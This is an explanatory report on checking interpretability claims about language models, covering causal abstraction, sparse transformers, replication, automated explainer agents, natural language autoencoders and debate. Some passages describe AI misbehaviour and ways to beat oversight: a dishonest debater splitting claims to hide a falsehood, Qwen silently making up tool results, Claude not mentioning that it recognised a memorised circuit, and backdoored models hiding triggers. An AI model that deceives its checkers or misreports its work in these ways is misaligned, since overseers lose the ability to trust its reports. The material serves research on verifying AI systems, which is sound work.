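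They studied only a few behaviours in detail, and their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but not what function connects them. But they published their code and the decomposed model for others to use. In *Exploration fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon participant adjusted the model's handling of German by training a single piece whose description mentioned only German. This worked better than training several related pieces, which is modest evidence that the description was right.

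### Matching a description to a network

Teams would also need a common way to state what a part does. One candidate is causal abstraction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that, by this standard, a high-level description is correct if interventions on it have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

Suppose a researcher claims that a model adds three numbers a, b and c by first computing s = a + b and then s + c, and that certain activations hold s. The test goes as follows:

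1. Give the model 2, 3 and 4. It answers 9.
2. Give it 5, 1 and 7, for which s is 6, and save the activations that supposedly hold s.
3. Run 2, 3 and 4 again, but put the saved activations in place of the model's own.
4. According to the description, the answer should now be 6 + 4 = 10. Check whether the model gives this answer.

Researchers call this form of patching an interchange intervention. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures how well a description fits a network by the share of these interventions after which the description and the network give the same output.

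A result like this could serve as the statement of a lemma. A second team studying how the model uses the sum could start from "these activations hold a + b" without repeating the first team's search. But the statement would have to include the score and the range of numbers tested, and the second team could rely on it only within that range.

The result also depends on how researchers translate activations into the variable s. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines whether causal abstraction is enough if this translation can be non-linear. If the activations hold only a and b, a very flexible translation could do the addition itself, and the researcher would credit the network with a sum it never computed. Allowing only simple translations reduces this risk, but researchers may then miss a variable the network stores in a complicated form.

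### Networks that are easier to take apart

Researchers can train a model whose parts are easier to separate than those of an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

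In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to opening marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

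The circuit uses nine connections, and its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. A reviewer could look at all of them, which makes this circuit much more like a lemma with a short list of conditions. A circuit that counts nested brackets was less self-contained. Its main components had 283 outside connections, and components that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217.

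Researchers used the bracket circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit averages over the preceding text to estimate how deeply brackets are nested, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure on new inputs is a harder test of the circuit than matching the model's outputs on the examples used to find it.

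Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to write the other type.

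Other researchers have built on OpenAI's published models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in one of them and explained a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, but this did not work in ordinary models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that when developers build interpretability into training, larger models separate concepts more cleanly than smaller ones. The company was measuring its own method, but its results agree with OpenAI's finding that larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and small circuits.

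### Shared tools and shared tests

Teams that study the same model save work by using the same tools. Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse a model's features and experiment with them without their own hardware. In May 2025 Anthropic published code for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and Neuronpedia hosts a version of it. By August people had made more than 7,000 graphs there, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Researchers have also published ready-made sets of features, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

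Most academic computers can't run large open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs them on its own machines and lets researchers examine and change their activations remotely. Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025 and announced a collaboration with NDIF in January 2026.

Common benchmarks let teams compare methods on the same tasks. *MIB* (2025) uses interchange interventions to test whether a method has found where a model holds a given variable. It also tests methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, describes how a workshop turned MIB into an open competition. SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders. The newer SynthSAEBench does so with 16,000 artificial features, so that the right answer is known.

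Shared tools have let several groups rebuild attribution graphs and reproduce many of the original findings on small models. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the graph also showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", although some paths led straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

In other cases, the parts researchers found depended on the tool they used. In 2023, researchers described how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied a different method to the same model and found useful structure, but the method divided the computation differently. Many of the features it found responded only to a narrow range of years, and one favoured even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task.

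Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar mismatch for addition. Other researchers had found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show something more like a lookup table. If one team described a calculation's input as a helix and another described the calculation as a lookup table, their explanations would not fit together, even if both predicted the right sums.

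### What happened to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, is an example of a published method that others could quickly test and improve. Anthropic sent an advance draft of its paper to an outside reviewer, whose team tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B before writing *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. An AI coding agent did much of the work. The team used 25 texts instead of Anthropic's thousand and found broadly similar results. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping an intermediate step changed the model's answer more than swapping the answer itself, but in Qwen the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

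Others then changed the method to make the R-lens, which calculates the sensitivities differently without altering the model's output. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which provides files for several open models, describes the R-lens's readings as cleaner in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey included the change in their J++ lens, so Anthropic's own programme adopted an improvement made elsewhere. The two also published the code and the lenses, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia.

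*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, however, reports that the lens did worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 hardly changed the result. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the models in the other tests and may do less of the reasoning that the lens is meant to reveal. According to the review, tests must also suit a model's ability, and AI agents can implement them wrongly. The failure could therefore be due to the lens, the model or the test.

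One commenter on the review used a published lens to detect when a smaller Qwen model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746, and a simple word-frequency method scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test did not show that looking inside the model was better than counting words.

### Do models plan their rhymes?

Several studies have followed up Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. The original researchers gave the model a line about a carrot and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Suppressing these features and inserting one for "green" changed the last word only when done at the line break. In 25 other poems, inserting a planned word made the line end with it 70% of the time.

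In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In all seven combinations of model, features and rhyme, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Claude. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme, where pushing the model towards a word can work even if the model has not planned the rhyme. At the line break, the inserted word usually became the first word of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

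Results differ in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The more capable ones had features for an upcoming word, such as "accountant", which made them write "an" rather than "a" before it. In rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers could predict the rhyme from activations at the line break, compared with activations at the first word after it. The line break's advantage grew from 0.11 in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage. A classifier can find information that a model never uses, so this is weaker evidence of planning than an intervention would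 provide.

The most likely explanation is that rhyme planning appears only in larger models, so both Anthropic and Jacopin are right about the models they studied. Jacopin says the result limits the original claim rather than refuting it. But their methods also differed. Anthropic traced features back from the model's finished line, while Jacopin had to search for features that promote rhyming words and could have missed a plan stored in another form. Anthropic also did not report how strong its interventions were. Nobody outside the company can settle this by repeating the experiment, because neither Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights nor its features are public.

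### Why replication is rare

Closed weights make much of the field's best-known work hard for outsiders to check. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several of the measurements it reviews come from companies' own reports on models that outsiders cannot access. Outsiders can examine the methods and test them on open models, but a different result may only mean that the models differ.

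Explanations also go out of date. A circuit or a set of pieces describes one model's weights, and developers release new models every few months. Group theorists could reasonably spend decades on their proofs because a proven lemma stays valid. Even on the same model, two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can give different features. *Position* (2025), which calls for more consistent features, points out that researchers then have to identify and label the features again.

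Researchers have no agreed format for their claims either. Lean users can check whether two people have proved the same statement, but two descriptions of a circuit may use different units, prompts and measures of success. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) develops a test for whether two interpretations are equivalent. Its list of definitions gives formal entries for circuits and causal abstraction, but "N/A" for "mechanistic explanation".

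Even running another team's code can be difficult. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated system for checking interpretability research. The system often failed because software was missing or activations had unexpected dimensions. In one case the code ran but produced a score of 0.72 three times, while the original report gave 0.66. Although the new score was better, the discrepancy casts doubt on how the original was measured.

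Such checks take time and bring little credit, since journals and conferences mostly reward new results. The BlackboxNLP workshop tried to change this in 2026 with a reproducibility challenge, which asked teams to compare published findings with random and trivial baselines and to test them on other data and languages. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a permanent platform for replications and partial results that do not fit into a paper. The platform would also record which arguments each claim depends on. If a replication failed, researchers could look up every later claim that relied on the result.

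## Can AI systems explain a model if others check the explanations?

AI agents could do much of the explaining and replicating that is too slow for teams of people. In mathematics, AI already writes formal proofs too long for anyone to read, and a kernel can check them by applying fixed rules to a precise text. An AI-written explanation of a model is usually a few sentences of English about a large set of numbers, and no fixed rules determine whether they are true. Researchers have therefore looked for other checks that work even if nobody trusts the explainer.

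### Predicting when a neuron is active

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 and to score them. The method, known as automated interpretability, has three steps:

1. An explainer model sees passages of text with a number beside each word, which shows how active the neuron was there. It proposes a description, such as "months of the year".
2. A simulator model sees the description and some passages, but not the neuron's activity. It predicts how active the neuron will be at each word.
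3. A program compares the predictions with the real activity. The score is usually their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The program in step 3 ignores how convincing the description sounds, so it is a little like a kernel. But the score also depends on the simulator and the choice of passages. This was the project that could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons.

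A wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds to the names of months, even when they are people's names. The explainer is given only passages about dates and proposes "months of the year". The test contains 100 words, of which 10 are months in dates and none are people's names. The simulator correctly predicts activity at those 10 words and nowhere else, so the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 1.

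Now someone searches for counterexamples and adds 10 mentions of women called April or June. The simulator predicts no activity there, but the neuron is active at all 10. The correlation over the 110 words falls to 0.67. A good search also looks for text where the description predicts activity but the neuron is inactive.

Held-out interventions test whether the neuron has the effect that its description implies. The explainer writes the description without seeing their results, so it cannot adjust the description to fit them. In the invented example, a researcher could switch the neuron off in a story about a woman called April. If the model then makes mistakes about who April is, the neuron does more than represent months.

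Descriptions by human experts can fail in the same way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 other texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

A low score can be misleading too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a human review of 100 descriptions that an AI judge had scored zero. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. More than half of the apparent failures came from the checking. The reference description, which another AI had written, was at fault in 43.5% of cases, and the judge was wrong in 11%. Most of the rest involved features that were active too rarely for anyone to describe well.

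### Agents that run experiments

Newer systems design their own experiments. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small networks in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* The researchers knew what each of the 163 parts did, because the networks had learned to follow short programs step by step. For each part, an agent looks at the part's activity, proposes a hypothesis and runs an intervention to test it. If the test fails, the agent proposes another hypothesis, up to three in all.

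| AI model behind the agent | Parts given the right role | Networks whose task it identified | Code that ran without errors | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

Even the best agent assigned the wrong role to about one in five parts, though there were only five possible roles. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed.

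Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model without the prescribed steps. It identified the task in about 77% of cases, as often as the structured agent did, so grading only the final answers would not have revealed that the two agents worked differently. Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed from example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

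In a harder test, three agents explained a 10-part circuit that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. People graded the description of each part. Claude got 8 right and 2 partly right. GPT-5.4 got 6 right, 3 partly right and 1 wrong, while Gemini got 7 wrong. Gemini often mistook activity that only accompanied the answer for its cause.

### Letting the outcome decide

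The judge's opinion matters less if an experiment can settle the claim. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents looked for odd behaviour in language models and edited the prompt to explain it. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B received a script with the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies `max` by a random fraction, rounds down, and adds `min`. Gemma's output gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11.

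The investigating agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma, so it replaced them with "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30, a drop of 83 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim that an edit changes a behaviour as true if the behaviour's frequency changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes by at most 15.

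This check is closer to a kernel than a judge's score is. A careless investigator can waste time on pointless edits but cannot make a false claim pass, except by luck in the sampling. However, the check covers much less than a kernel's does. It establishes what one edit does to one prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the broader explanations agents write from such results as verified. The experiment also shows that the names matter, but not which parts of Gemma respond to them.

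Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test three tools that read a model's activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and models trained to answer questions about activations. An AI predictor received a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoders usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated that the feature caused it in only 0.6% of cases.

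The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find planted objectives, which show up as concepts that the conversation gives no reason to expect. The cause of an ordinary mistake is often harder to pick out because it is already in the prompt, among many things that didn't cause the mistake.

### Invented details in text readouts

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that when a natural language autoencoder rebuilds an activation from its description, this shows only that the text identifies the activation. The text could still be wrong about the activation, just as the name "Shorty" identifies a very tall man if everyone calls him that.

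*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows experimentally that this can happen. These systems normally begin by learning from Claude's guesses about what a model is representing, but in this experiment one learned from statements that Claude was asked to make false. After training, it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, almost as much as the 70% of a normally trained system. An AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal system, which had started at 21%.

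Training did remove falsehoods that carried no information. When the researchers had Claude end every description with a remark that Carthage must be destroyed, the remark disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. But a false sentence can survive if it varies with the activation, because the rebuilding model can learn what it stands for. The descriptions may also score well because they usually quote the last word of the passage correctly, and that part of the description matters most for the rebuild.

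Developers measure invented content by splitting each description into separate claims and having an AI judge compare them with the passage the model was reading. In Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about theme matched the passage, compared with 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% of claims about details.

The results were worse for four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the passage contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in these systems' descriptions. In an example from a system they trained or tested for the model Qwen, the passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Yet an AI that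 saw only the released systems' descriptions picked the passage's true continuation from ten options in 97–99% of cases. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but a reader can't rely on any single sentence in them.

A claim that the passage doesn't support may still be true of the model. For example, a model may suspect it is being tested when nothing in the text mentions a test, and this might be what an auditor most wants to know. The usual measure counts such a claim as invented, and comparing it with the passage cannot confirm it.

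Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as the rebuilds improved. Both groups used AI judges, but they tested different models with different measures, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

The rebuilding model helps somewhat with checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim usually hurt the rebuild more than losing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They also paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, which made the rebuild only slightly worse. This is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording, although the describing and rebuilding models could still misuse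 ordinary words in the same way, and that misuse could survive translation.

Rewarding accuracy directly can make descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* when they used an AI judge throughout training to reward claims it could confirm and penalise those it could refute. One passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary system invented a Berkeley student organisation and a club at Loyola, while the system trained with the judge mentioned only a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate while adding much less vagueness.

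Bazzani and Mossing also built tests with known answers. In one, Qwen3-8B had to guess facts about authors, such as their native language. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the authors' texts. In another, Qwen had to look up information with a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so, then checked whether the descriptions revealed this. On transcripts where Qwen had not made up a result, only about 1% of descriptions wrongly suggested that it had. Tests like these show whether a system is useful for a particular purpose, even when many of its sentences are false.

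### Debate over one disputed step

A judge who cannot read a long argument may still be able to check one step of it. In debate, one AI defends a claim and another attacks it, and the dispute narrows until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the calculation, and the critic disputes a call to an outside library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the program.

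A dishonest debater can defeat this method by splitting an easy question into hard ones. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two huge primes is not prime, but finding its factors could take an infeasible amount of computation. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. The critic knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false but cannot tell which.

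The same trick could work with explanations of models. The claim "no other part of the model affects this answer" splits into separate claims about thousands of parts. If a prediction fails, a critic might know that the explanation leaves something out but still be unable to find the missing part.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true, so no critic has to find the false claim. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, its reward is proportional to the estimator's error. The two continue with that subclaim, and human judgement decides the last round.

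Suppose one of 10 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the mistake again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and the prover gains almost nothing.

The guarantee depends on how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If claims are split over d levels, they prove two things:

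- On nearly all questions, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here a is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation.

A prover that is right half the time can therefore earn only about half as much reward as one that is always right, so training favours correct answers.

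The honest prover needs to know the answer to every subclaim and have a stable way of splitting the question. Human judgement in the last round must be right, and training must reach a point where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. Each claim must also split into only a few subclaims, because the limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. If no stable argument exists, the method may reject a true claim, but a good estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from profiting.

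Stability matters a great deal for explanations of models. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable results would have to be wrong to overturn it. An explanation that needs all of 50 parts to be right has a ρ of 50, because errors in different parts can add up. With a ρ that high, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is tiny. Debate therefore suits conclusions with several independent lines of evidence better than long arguments in which every step must be right.

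The guarantee has an ordinary written proof. An earlier version's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, and three of the authors found and corrected it. Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges on standard question sets. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, these experiments show some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate. But success on such questions is only indirect evidence that debate helps in judging claims about a model's internals.

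An experiment could end a debate about a model's internals. For example, if a critic disputes that the model goes from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas", the judge could have someone replace the Texas features and see whether the answer changes. But a debater that wins honestly could still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and still disclose information it shouldn't.

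### Do the explainer and the judge make the same mistakes?

Most of these methods use one AI to check another. If two judges each miss 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of false claims. If they have the same blind spots, they both miss the same 10%, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help.

Natural language autoencoders rely heavily on related models. The describing model and the rebuilding model both start as copies of the model they explain. In Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6, another Claude model wrote the descriptions used at the start of training, and a third judged whether claims were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor might be unable to put its secret trigger into words, even if other tools could detect it. A copy of that model might have the same limitation.

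It is not clear that using a copy of a model to explain it has any advantage over using a different model. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the changes in the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. Using a different model would therefore have been no worse in this test, but the models worked from text, and the result may be different for explainers that read activations.

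Models from different companies are not independent either, because they are trained on much of the same text. Haklay and colleagues had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 explain six published circuits, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. Both models had memorised the published circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Claude could list that circuit's attention heads and their functions without running an experiment. During the test, it had not mentioned recognising the circuit.

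Haklay and colleagues mixed Claude's experimental results with shuffled ones to test whether it was using the evidence at all. Its accuracy fell sharply when the shuffled results exceeded about 70% of the mixture, so it was not working from memory alone. With fewer shuffled results, memory might have helped, or Claude might have recognised the pattern despite the noise.

The researchers then tried a check that needs neither a judge nor a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the groups of heads that human experts had proposed were much more coherent than random groups, and the agent's groups usually scored between the two. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that the description of what they do is right.

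Khan and colleagues faced a more direct conflict of interest, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both competed in their test and judged the written explanations. They counted the lower of the two judges' scores, so that neither model could raise its own result by grading itself generously. They also compared these scores with human graders' scores on a sample and found substantial agreement. This makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for the results, but the same plausible mistake can still persuade both people and AI judges.

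Independently written proof checkers can fail together too, as when two accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But the checkers implement the same written rules, so when one rejects a proof that another accepts, developers can look up the rule to see which is wrong. Breitner could even supply a proof that a checker accepts no false statement. If two AI judges disagree about whether a neuron represents months, no written rule settles the question, so someone has to run an experiment.

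Experiments with measured outcomes reduce the dependence on AI judges, as do planted objectives and evidence in a model's training data. Some dependence remains because somebody still has to think of the right experiment. In the invented example of the neuron for months, one sentence about a woman called April would expose the mistake, but neither the explainer nor its critic would write it if both overlooked that April can also be a name.
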